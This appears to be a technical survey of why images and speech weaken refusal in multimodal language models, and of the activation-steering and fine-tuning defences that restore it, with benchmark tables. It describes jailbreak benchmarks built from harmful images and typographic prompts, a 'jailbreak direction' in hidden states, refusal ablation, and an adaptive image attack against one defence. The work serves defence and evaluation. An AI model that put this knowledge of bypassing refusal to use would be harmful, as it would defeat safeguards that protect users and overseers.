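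The paper's derivation adds $h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}}$, as above, but its final formula subtracts the same vector. The error is in both the preprint and the published version. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the text state was $(3,1)$ and the image state was $(1,5)$. If a blank image has the same effect as the original one, adding the vector gives $(3,1)$, as intended, while subtracting it gives $(-1,9)$, which is further from the text state than the uncorrected image state. A plot in the paper shows corrected states close to the text states, so the experiments probably added the vector.

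On VLSafe, the per-request version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the shared vector lowered it to 5.41%. The per-request version also slightly lowered the model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.0% to 66.1%. The 13B model's scores changed by less than one point.

The method almost guarantees the result for a blank image. With $h=h_{\text{blank}}$ and $\alpha=1$, the formula gives exactly $h_{\text{text}}$, so the model continues from the state it would have had without an image. The corrected unsafe rate is 1.24%, close to the 1.91% for text alone.

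Some of the safe answers are also confused rather than cautious. When asked how to hurt people with skis, the model corrected per request said it was sorry but didn't know what the user meant. With the shared vector at $\alpha=2$, it answered "I am not sure about something". Neither reply is harmful, so both would lower the unsafe rate, but a text-only model that recognised the harm would have refused more clearly.

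### ShiftDC and JRS-Rem: resetting one component

ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, changes only the refusal component:

$$h'=h-\big[\hat r\cdot(h-h_{\text{cap}})\big]\hat r$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\hat r$ gives $\hat r\cdot h'=\hat r\cdot h_{\text{cap}}$. The corrected state therefore has the refusal component of the captioned request and keeps everything else from the image. The method works as follows:

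1. Before use, it computes the direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless examples, with captions in place of images.
2. For each new input, the model writes a caption of the image.
3. A second extra pass processes the request with this caption and records $h_{\text{cap}}$.
4. The model processes the original input, and the method corrects its state at the chosen layers. Starting from a middle layer worked best, and correcting all 32 layers worked worst.

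If the refusal component is what matters, ShiftDC should make a model about as safe as replacing the image with a caption, which an older defence called ECSO does. On MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 70.5% without a defence, 48.8% with ECSO and 43.6% with ShiftDC. ECSO lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 30.5 to 25.4, while the score with ShiftDC was 30.4. Restoring one component therefore made the model at least as safe as using a caption did, without discarding the image.

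The remaining rate is high mainly because five of the 13 categories, including legal and financial advice, stayed above 90% with or without the correction. For illegal activity, the rate fell from 78.3% to 7.2%.

JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, has a similar formula but uses the jailbreak direction $d$, which leads from refused to answered harmful requests:

$$h'=h-\big[d\cdot(h-h_{\text{text}})\big]d\qquad\text{if}\quad\frac{d\cdot(h-h_{\text{text}})}{\lVert h-h_{\text{text}}\rVert}>0.2$$

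The correction resets the internal state's component along the direction $d$ to its value for the text alone, so it needs no caption. Estimating $d$ requires 50 answered and 50 refused requests, and each new input requires two extra passes over the prompt. The model applies the correction at every layer where the shift exceeds the threshold, but only when computing the first token of the answer.

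On HADES, JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Using directions estimated from two other datasets gave unsafe rates of 13.2% and 13.6%, so the result doesn't depend on fitting the direction to HADES. In a test of 100 requests, an attacker who knew the method and optimised part of the image against it raised the rate only from 12% to 14%.

ScienceQA accuracy stayed at 64.0% with a threshold of 0.2 but fell to 59.3% when the method corrected every shift towards the jailbreak direction. The threshold therefore preserves accuracy on ordinary questions because it makes the method intervene rarely, and the intervention itself can lower accuracy.

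### VLM-Guard and MARS: strengthening refusal

The remaining image methods don't compare the input with a version of itself, so they need no extra passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, took 64 harmful and 64 harmless text queries, subtracted the states of the harmless ones from those of the harmful ones, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the differences. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $V$ and $h$ written as a row vector, the paper first describes removing them:

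$$h'=h-hV^{\top}V$$

It says this minimises the influence of the image. But the directions come from harmful and harmless text, so they should mainly represent harmfulness or refusal. Removing them alone would resemble the ablation that makes models stop refusing. The paper's final formula instead starts from the original state and adds the same component:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,hV^{\top}V\qquad\text{if}\quad v_1\cdot h>0$$

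Here $v_1$ is the most important direction, and the condition is meant to select harmful requests. The method makes this addition at every prompt position. It is best understood as a way to amplify refusal rather than as a projection away from images. With a blank image, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses on 100 requests from 34% to 6%.

MARS, from D'Incà and colleagues, also strengthens refusal conditionally, but first subtracts $\mu$, the average state for plain coloured images. It then adds $\alpha s\hat r$ to the state, with

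$$s=\max\big(0,\ \hat r\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\rho}{s}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from $h-\mu$ to the nearer of two averages, one for refused and one for accepted text requests, both also centred. Multiplying out, $s$ cancels:

$$h'=\begin{cases}h+\rho\,\hat r & \text{if } \hat r\cdot(h-\mu)>0\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The push therefore doesn't grow with how strongly the state points towards refusal. Suppose the refused average is at $(4,0)$ and the accepted average at $(-4,0)$, where the first coordinate is the refusal component. A centred image state of $(1,3)$ is 4.24 from the refused average, so MARS adds 4.24 to its refusal component and moves it to $(5.24,3)$. A state of $(0.1,3)$ is further away and gets a push of 4.92, while a state of $(-0.1,3)$ gets none. MARS in effect classifies each input as safe or unsafe and gives every unsafe one a large push.

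MARS needs harmful and harmless text and some plain images, but no harmful images. It steers at a single layer, chosen by testing how well each layer separates safe from unsafe text. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer instead, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe images.

The method also works on video in some models. VideoSafetyBench pairs harmful videos with harmless-sounding prompts. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on it rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, although neither the direction nor the centring used any video. InternVL 3.5's rate rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The method mostly preserved usefulness, except in Qwen3.5, whose accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. That is a loss of about a quarter of its score, though D'Incà and colleagues describe it as modest over-refusal.

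Counting refusal phrases can also overstate safety. On HADES, 88.3% of InternVL 3.5's answers under MARS contained a refusal phrase, but a safety classifier labelled only 79.8% safe. At least 8.5% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were labelled unsafe.

### SARSteer: steering speech with text

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SARSteer* that steering vectors computed from speech failed badly in two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. They converted harmful requests to speech and paired each with a harmless request in similar words. For example, a request to fake a bank statement was paired with a question about how to obtain an official one.

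One vector was the average state of the harmless spoken requests minus that of the harmful ones. This is the reverse of the usual refusal direction, so we would expect adding it to weaken refusal. Another vector, from answered harmful requests to refused ones, does point towards refusal, so its failure is more informative. Adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate on a spoken version of FigStep from 51.6% to 90.8%, and Kimi-Audio's from 15.6% to 30.7%.

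Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the hidden states are arranged. In two-dimensional plots, harmful and harmless text overlapped in the early layers and separated later, while harmful and harmless speech were separate throughout. They argue that speech therefore has no shared space in which to steer from one to the other. I don't think the geometry alone supports this, because two separate groups still have a well-defined difference between their averages.

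The plotting method, t-SNE, also doesn't preserve distances between groups. Foo and Lee successfully steered Qwen2.5-Omni with a direction fitted on speech, so the failure may be specific to these models or to how the vectors were applied.

SARSteer replaces the speech vectors with one derived from text:

1. It runs 100 harmful spoken requests twice, once as they are and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to the written instruction that accompanies the audio.
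2. It subtracts the average state of the original requests from that of the extended ones. The audio is the same in both, so the difference $v$ should mostly reflect the added refusal.
3. It finds the ten main directions $U$ in which the states of 100 harmless spoken requests vary, and removes them from $v$ so that steering disturbs harmless requests less.
4. It adds the result to the state of every input, harmful or not, with no extra passes:

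$$h'=h+\alpha\,(I-UU^{\top})\,v$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate on spoken FigStep fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, and Kimi-Audio's fell from 15.6% to 10.0%. Lin and colleagues also report a balanced score, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused. It rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. A model with a balanced score of 80% could still refuse up to 40% of harmless requests. Without step 3, the unsafe rate was similar but the balanced score was lower.

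### Safety gains and their costs

The table shows one main result for each method. A dash means that the main results include no such measurement.

| Method | Model and test | Judge | Unsafe rate | Usefulness | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM, per request | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.5% → 3.2% | ScienceQA 68.0 → 66.1 | – |
| ShiftDC | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-SafetyBench | Refusal phrases | 70.5% → 43.6% | MM-Vet 30.5 → 30.4 | – |
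| JRS-Rem | LLaVA-1.5-7B, HADES | Majority of a phrase list and two safety classifiers | 84.9% → 12.4% | MM-Vet 32.1 → 31.6 | – |
| VLM-Guard | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text requests with a blank image | LlamaGuard-7b | 34% → 6% | – | – |
| MARS | Gemma 3 4B, HADES | Llama Guard | 62.6% → 17.9% | MMMU 39.8 → 39.8 | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| SARSteer | Qwen2-Audio, spoken FigStep | Language model | 51.6% → 10.8% | AirBench 7.43 → 7.53 | Balanced score only |

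Zou and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking the model whether harmless requests were harmful, rather than by counting refusals. The share of these requests that it wrongly classified as harmful rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests and judges differ. Wei and colleagues compared three of the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B under the same conditions. For the two safety tests, they used images that combine a picture with harmful keywords.

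| Method | Unsafe rate, HADES | Unsafe rate, MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |
| CMRM, per request | 74.5% | 48.7% | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 64.1 | 1,573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |

CMRM did far worse in Wei and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, possibly because the corrected models were giving nearly the same answer to everything. The evidence is their scores on MME, which has 14 subtests and asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". A subtest's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, so a model that always answers "No" gets 50 points per subtest, or 700 in total. With CMRM, the three models scored 680, 702 and 640.

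The correction may have removed too much information about the image. A sign error is another possible cause, since Wei and colleagues write that their version subtracts the vector but don't make clear which way the vector points. A wrong sign would push states further along the image shift, and doing this also produced indiscriminate "No" answers in Han and colleagues' experiment. However, a wrong sign should also have weakened refusal, whereas the unsafe rates fell on both benchmarks in the table.

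JRS-Rem has an advantage partly because the comparison comes from its own paper and its direction was estimated from HADES. Its lead on MM-SafetyBench is more convincing. JRS-Rem also had much less to correct in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where it lowered the unsafe rate on HADES from 2.4% to 0.9%.

A correction can sometimes improve usefulness as well, as Han and colleagues' joint removal of image-related directions did.

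### What a successful correction proves

A lower unsafe rate shows that changing the hidden state can change the answer, but not that the method reversed the image's effect. The rate would also fall if the method pushed every input towards refusal, or disrupted the model so much that it couldn't answer anything usefully.

Comparing a correction with random vectors of the same size can rule out general disturbance as the cause of its effect. In Wei and colleagues' test, the unsafe rate on HADES was 84.2% after removing a random component and 12.4% after removing the jailbreak component. Yin and colleagues' random vectors also restored far fewer refusals than the image shift in most settings. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so this control can't rule out that the correction works as a general push towards refusal.

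Harmless requests can reveal needless refusals if they resemble harmful ones. Standard usefulness tests are too easy to do this, as Lin and colleagues showed with two written safety instructions. On AirBench, an ordinary audio benchmark, the instructions raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate from 1.2% to less than 3%. On harmless counterparts of harmful requests, the rate rose from 21.6% to 36.0% with one instruction and 63.6% with the other. The image methods' stable MME and ScienceQA scores are therefore little evidence about needless refusals. MARS's low refusal rate on safe images is better evidence, but a request to caption a safe image is also far from borderline.

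Text-only prompts provide another check, because a method that only undoes the image shift should change nothing when there is no image. ShiftDC and JRS-Rem make no correction in this case, since the difference in their formulas is zero. VLM-Guard lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate on plain text from 15% to 4%, so at least part of its effect is extra refusal unrelated to images.

If a correction only undid the image's effect, the unsafe rate should also stop near the text-only rate. On the jailbreak prompts that Liu, Shang and colleagues paired with photographs, CMRM's per-request correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate to 4.6%, well below the 12.7% for text alone. The correction must have done more than restore the text model's behaviour, and the confused replies may show part of what else it did.

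JRS-Rem resets the state's jailbreak component to its value for the text alone. On HADES requests where only the image is harmful, this lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate from 67.0% to 35.3%. The reason is also unclear here, because the text alone contains nothing to refuse. The rest of the state may still carry the harm from the image and, after the reset, be able to trigger refusal. Or the model may be giving vague answers rather than refusing.

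ShiftDC is the best of these methods for testing cause because its formula can move the refusal component in either direction, while JRS-Rem and MARS can only push towards refusal. Researchers could therefore use ShiftDC to check whether a reset also removes the extra refusals that a blank image causes in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The reverse experiment would be just as useful. Researchers could take text requests that a model refuses, add the shift that an image causes, and see whether the model starts to answer. Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment by adding the jailbreak direction to refused requests, but those requests already had images, and they based the size of the addition on successful attacks instead of each request's own shift.

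Even if a correction passed all these tests, it wouldn't show why the image shifted the internal state. Removing the shift would restore refusal whether the shift came from unfamiliar visual tokens or from a learned tendency to comply with requests that include images.

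## Training against the modality gap

Run-time corrections leave the weights unchanged and must be applied to every request. Training can instead change where inputs are projected or how the backbone responds to them. Some methods penalise the distance between image and text representations, some add images to the safety data, and some train the backbone on text alone in the hope that refusal will transfer to other modalities.

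### ReGap: moving visual tokens closer to text

The ordinary caption loss has no term that keeps projected vectors near text. ReGap, from Yang and colleagues, adds one. Let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the visual tokens of an image and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the token embeddings of the accompanying text. The added loss is the average squared distance over all pairs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}\lVert v_a-t_b\rVert^2}{mn},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$$

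The distances are so large that they would dominate the caption loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pre}}$. A short warm-up therefore sets the scaling factor $\alpha$ to $\mathcal L_{\text{pre}}/\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$, and $\alpha$ then stays fixed. If the caption loss were 3 and the average squared distance $\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$ were 1,500, $\alpha$ would be 0.002.

Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching between images and text, but the algebra suggests something cruder. With $\bar t$ as the average of the text embeddings,

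$$\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}=\frac1m\sum_{a}\lVert v_a-\bar t\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_{b}\lVert t_b-\bar t\rVert^2$$

The backbone is frozen at this stage, so the second term is constant. The loss therefore pulls every visual token towards the same average point, whatever its patch shows. Suppose the text is "cat" at $(1,0)$ and "car" at $(0,1)$. A visual token at "cat" has a loss of 1, while one halfway between the two words has a loss of 0.5. Only the caption loss trains the projector to keep the tokens of different patches apart.

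Most of the distance penalty also comes from the vector length of visual tokens. Shortening a LLaVA-1.5 visual token from the average length of 40 to 1.08, the length of a token embedding, would remove more than 99% of its penalty, even if its direction didn't change. ReGap may therefore work mainly by shortening visual tokens, which a normalisation layer could do more directly.

ReGap applies its penalty at the input layer because caption training changes only the projector, whose output is the backbone's input. Applying the penalty to the first three layers or the last layer worked less well. On the photographs in HADES, the unsafe rate was 68.3% without ReGap, 52.0% with the penalty at the input, and about 63% with either alternative. Applying the penalty during instruction tuning hardly helped and could make the model's output useless.

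The table gives the main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, tuned with LoRA. The text column is for Vicuna-7B, the original backbone.

| Test | Text alone | Without ReGap | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated images | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, photographs | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
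| MM-SafetyBench, written words | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The "up to 16.3%" reduction in the paper's abstract refers to HADES photographs and is measured in percentage points. The average fell by 5.6 points, about 15% of the difference between LLaVA and its text backbone. The average usefulness score over ten benchmarks fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5.

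ReGap lowered the average unsafe rate more in two other models. ShareGPT4V's rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, though the MiniGPT-4 tests covered only HADES.

These experiments are better evidence about cause than the correlation between the gap and the unsafe rate, because the models with and without ReGap went through the same instruction tuning. Reducing the gap seems to make some answers safer, but the size of the gap can't be the main influence on refusal in LLaVA. LLaVA with ReGap had a smaller measured gap than ordinary ShareGPT4V and still had a higher average unsafe rate.

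### Text-guided alignment: matching images to their captions

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, locate the problem deeper in the backbone. They collected 20,531 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and generated a caption for each. They then asked models to describe either the image or the caption, and counted how often a language model classified the response as free of toxic content.

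To find where refusal begins, they used LogitLens to get a probability $P_j(x)$ for every vocabulary item $x$ at each layer $j$, and measured the change from the layer below:

$$D_j(x)=\log\frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

Refusal "activates" at the first layer where a word of apology, such as "sorry", has the largest increase. The model had instructions to begin with such a word if the input was toxic, so the method may partly locate where the model follows them.

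Two interventions support the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues blocked attention to a caption's toxic words, which reduced safe responses most when they blocked it in the activation layers. They also added the caption's average hidden state to the image positions, which increased safe responses, again most clearly in those layers. However, the caption names the harmful object, so adding its hidden state supplies information about harm as well as moving the image closer to text.

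Their training method, TGA, uses two texts for each image. One is a caption $C$ that LLaVA-1.5-13B writes. The other is a related text $R$ from a collection of 1.158 million, which goes into the model's input beside the image. Let $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ be the average hidden states over the image, caption and retrieved text at layer $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{guide}}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-\cos(I_j,C_j)+\log\big(1+e^{-(\cos(I_j,C_j)-\cos(R_j,C_j))}\big)\Big]$$

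The first term makes the image's embedding point in the same direction as its caption's. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which discourages it from copying the retrieved text. Training adds these terms to the usual language-modelling loss.

ReGap mainly reduces the length of visual token vectors. TGA compares only the directions of vectors, so it ignores length. It also compares averages, so a small patch showing a knife could remain poorly aligned if the rest of the picture matched the caption.

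The table gives the percentage of safe responses. All three columns use Mistral-7B as the backbone, but LLaVA-1.6 and TGA had different training data.

| Subject | Caption, original backbone | Image, LLaVA-1.6 | Image, TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.5% | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Blood | 12.3% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Alcohol | 32.5% | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Cigarettes | 22.6% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
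| Guns | 52.5% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Knives | 45.9% | 1.2% | 29.4% |

TGA recovered about 63% of the backbone's average rate on captions, without any images chosen for safety training. It scored about the same as or better than a LLaVA-1.5 model with the same backbone on ordinary image tasks. But ECSO, which replaces images with captions at run time, came within 0.8 to 3.4 points of TGA on every subject.

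The measure is doubtful because it can count needless refusals as successes. One of the paper's examples of success is a refusal to describe a man drinking beer in a bar, which most users would consider needless. Xu and colleagues don't report how often TGA refuses clearly harmless images, so part of the improvement could be excessive caution. On FigStep, where the requests are more clearly harmful, TGA still responded safely only 17.4% of the time.

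TGA also lets the backbone change. The first training stage updates only the projector, but instruction tuning can update all parameters. The gain could therefore come from the backbone learning to process images more like text, rather than from better projected inputs.

### VLGuard: adding images to safety training

Training on harmful requests with images doesn't require the images to resemble text. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduces VLGuard, a dataset for this kind of training. Its training set has 977 harmful images, each with one instruction and a safe response, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one harmless and one harmful instruction. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and responses.

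Developers can mix the safety data into instruction tuning or fine-tune the model on it afterwards, along with 5,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B afterwards took less than an hour on two graphics processors. The model's rate of unsafe responses fell from 90.4% to 0% on FigStep, from 87.5% to 0.9% on harmful instructions with harmless images, and from 72.6% to 0.2% on harmful images. The model also refused images that violated privacy, even when Zong and colleagues left that category out of the training data.

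But after training, the model refused 19.2% of harmless text requests that sound alarming, up from 8.8%. When trained without the 5,000 ordinary examples, it refused 58.4%. The unsafe rates come from phrase matching, so they mostly show that the model learned to refuse, which is easier than learning what is harmful.

Variants of the VLGuard dataset suggest that the content of its images contributes little. Wang, Guan and colleagues replaced the images with random harmless ones and still got unsafe rates of at most 0.2% on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replacing the detailed refusals with a single stock sentence worked about as well. The images did matter for a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3, which had an unsafe rate of 38.4% on FigStep when trained with unrelated images, but 0% with the original ones.

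Safety training can increase needless refusals much more in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result from Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard training raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95% in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The same paper found that refusal rates differed between kinds of task. On one benchmark, its untrained model refused 78.0% of harmful requests posed as questions about an image, but only 9.7% of those that asked it to mark the location of something in the image. Training that included both tasks raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. Refusal can therefore fail when the form of the answer is unfamiliar, even if the encoder is the same.

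### Learning when an image makes a request dangerous

Some requests are harmful only when combined with an image. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle such requests using MSSBench, which pairs the same instruction with images that make it either safe or dangerous. The model should help in the first case and warn or refuse in the second.

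They also built MIRage, a successor to VLGuard with 4,000 harmful examples of two images each, plus 500 ordinary examples. The responses describe the images and explain the danger before refusing. A typical test case pairs an image of a camera with one of a bedroom, which together suggest hidden surveillance.

The table shows how often InternVL2.5-8B responded appropriately on MSSBench after different kinds of training.

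| Training | Safe situations | Dangerous situations | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 99.7% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Text-only safety data | 99.3% | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 23.7 |
| VLGuard with reasoned responses | 88.3% | 35.4% | 23.8 |
| MIRage | 87.7% | 40.0% | 27.7 |

A model that couldn't tell the situations apart would score about 0 in the last column, however often it refused. By this measure, the reasoned responses made VLGuard less cautious without making it better at telling safe situations from dangerous ones. MIRage was slightly better at this, but it still missed 60% of the dangerous situations.

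Ding and colleagues attribute the needless refusals of VLGuard-trained models to caution about images, because these models often refused harmless instructions that came with a blank white image. That explanation fits Qwen2-VL-7B, which refused 42.2% of the instructions with the blank image and 17.6% as text alone. InternVL2.5-8B refused 48.7% with the blank image but also 38.0% without it, so most of its extra caution did not depend on the image.

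MIRage did far better on its own test set, where InternVL2.5-8B's unsafe rate fell from more than 80% to about 0.2%. The model's average score on five general benchmarks also rose slightly, from 60.5% to 61.3%. But the same automated process created the training and test data, so MSSBench is probably a better guide to unfamiliar cases.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the image. In *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took ten harmful requests that a model had handled correctly and replaced their images with harmless ones. The model then responded appropriately to only half, apparently because the wording still triggered refusals. To discourage this, their training uses the model's response without the image as an extra example of a bad answer. LLaVA's rate of safe answers on their test set rose from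 61% to 89%, compared with 82% for ordinary preference optimisation.

Safety training with images doesn't have to change much of the backbone. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active for both harmful images and harmful text, but not for harmless inputs. They trained only the weights of these neurons, about 0.03% of the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the unsafe rate from 27.7% to 8.1% when the harm was mainly in the image and from 18.4% to 5.9% when it was mainly in the text.

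Disabling the neurons raised the unsafe rate for both kinds of harm by 20 to 31 points, while disabling random neurons changed it by less than 3. This suggests that part of the refusal mechanism serves both. However, the harmful text came with a harmless image, so these neurons may not be the ones that handle text without an image.

### Can training on text alone work?

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained the backbones of two finished vision-language models without showing them any images. The encoder and projector stayed frozen. Their method, textual unlearning, combines three losses:

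1. $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the usual loss on harmful answers to harmful requests. Training increases it, which makes those answers less likely.
2. $\ell_{\text{help}}$ is the loss on safe replies to the same requests, and training reduces it.
3. $\ell_{\text{utility}}$ measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original ones, and training reduces it too.

With the weights they used, the total to minimise is

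$$\mathcal L=-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}}+\ell_{\text{help}}+\ell_{\text{utility}}$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that put harmful objects in the image, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on a sample of another attack collection. Accuracy on ordinary image questions stayed at about 68%. Unlearning on FigStep's images instead reduced the unsafe rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, respectively, and took more than six times as long.

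Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that images add no benefit, but FigStep is a small set with only one kind of attack. When they used the more varied JailbreakV collection for ordinary fine-tuning, the rates fell to 7.9% and 6.8%. The variety of the data may matter more than whether it includes images.

If textual unlearning works, it counts against a strong version of the leading explanation, in which images put the backbone entirely outside the region that text training shapes. Let $G$ be the refusal margin and $\sigma$ the backbone's weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a text example changes the margin for a request with an image by approximately

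$$\Delta G(x_{\text{image}})\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\sigma G(x_{\text{image}})\cdot\nabla_\sigma\mathcal L(x_{\text{text}})$$

If the two inputs depended on the weights in unrelated ways, the dot product would be close to zero and text training would leave refusal with images unchanged. A large improvement means the two overlap, but the overlap could come from the written request, which is still ordinary text when an image accompanies it. The training might also have made the model refuse or fail more often whatever the input.

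Both concerns were justified. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the written query often reveals the harm. A classifier given only the text judged nearly all the harmful image-text pairs in four common benchmarks to be harmful. On these benchmarks, text-only fine-tuning worked about as well as training with images, raising LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of safe answers on VLSafe from 25.3% to 99.6%. Hu and colleagues then built a test of 2,241 pairs with harmless-sounding queries, on which text-only training did worse than training with images.

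They also repeated textual unlearning, which badly damaged the model. LLaVA scored 0 on both MME and MM-Vet and often repeated itself. The original study, however, found stable accuracy, so the method may be sensitive to its settings. Other text-only methods largely preserved the model's abilities, so training on text doesn't inherently cause this damage.

FigStep is a harder test for text-only training because the harmful request appears only as writing in the image. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, text-only fine-tuning lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's unsafe rate from 50.0% to 3.6%, while the model still handled 98.3% of MSSBench's safe situations correctly. This is good evidence that refusal learned from text can also apply to words the model receives through the encoder. But InternVL2.5-8B's rate fell only from 38.8% to 30.6%.

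Zong and colleagues had found almost no transfer. With a different text-only safety dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Their training also included 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, which may have reinforced compliance with requests that include images. The studies also used different judges, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

### Frozen parts and new encoders

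The methods differ in how much of the model they change and in what developers would have to repeat for another encoder.

| Method | What training changes | Work for a new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ReGap | The projector, before instruction tuning changes the backbone | Train the new projector with the same added loss |
| TGA | The projector first, then all parameters | Repeat the training with captions for the new inputs |
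| VLGuard and MIRage | The backbone, fully or through LoRA | Probably collect new safety data and train again |
| Textual unlearning | LoRA matrices in the backbone | Possibly none, unless later training changes the backbone |

Textual unlearning would be the easiest to extend, but Chakraborty and colleagues tested it only on images. Any later instruction tuning could also weaken refusal again, so developers would have to do the unlearning last or repeat it afterwards.

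### Why a small average gap can't guarantee refusal

ReGap and TGA both reduce averages, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Suppose a model refuses when the refusal component is above 2, and a harmful text request has a component of 3. If 95 images each lower it by 0.2 and 5 others each lower it by 4, the average fall is only 0.39, less than the 1 needed to reach the threshold. The model would nevertheless answer the request when it is paired with any of those five images.

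A guarantee would need a limit on the largest change that any allowed image can cause, and none of these methods provides one. VLGuard and textual unlearning don't target the distance. Low rates of unsafe responses after such training therefore show only that refusal works on the inputs tested.

Even removing the input gap completely isn't enough, since LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave many harmful answers in the nearest-word experiment.

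## Adding further kinds of input

Most measurements of weakened refusal used image inputs and models like LLaVA. Newer models often accept speech and video as well, and some were trained on several kinds of input from the start. These models can also give unsafe answers even when their refusal behaviour has not weakened, because a new kind of input can carry a risk that their text training did not cover.

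### Speech with harmful and harmless words

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech models in English and Chinese, two of them also in a version that reasons before answering. One part of the benchmark presents each harmful request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. In the other part, the words are harmless and only the sound makes an ordinary answer unsafe, for example when the voice asking how to drill holes in a wall is a child's.

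Speech hardly weakened refusal when the words were harmful. Without jailbreak techniques, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests as text and 92.1% as clean speech. Attacks spread over several turns reduced most models' refusal rates to below 15% on text, and refusal rates on speech fell somewhat less.

Other models do lose some safety with speech. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, found that safety was about 31% lower with speech than with text in Qwen2-Audio, and 22% lower in Phi-4-multimodal. They used one neutral synthetic voice throughout, so differences between speakers can't explain the drop. They attribute the difference between the models partly to how each one feeds audio into its backbone, but the models differ in many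 other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

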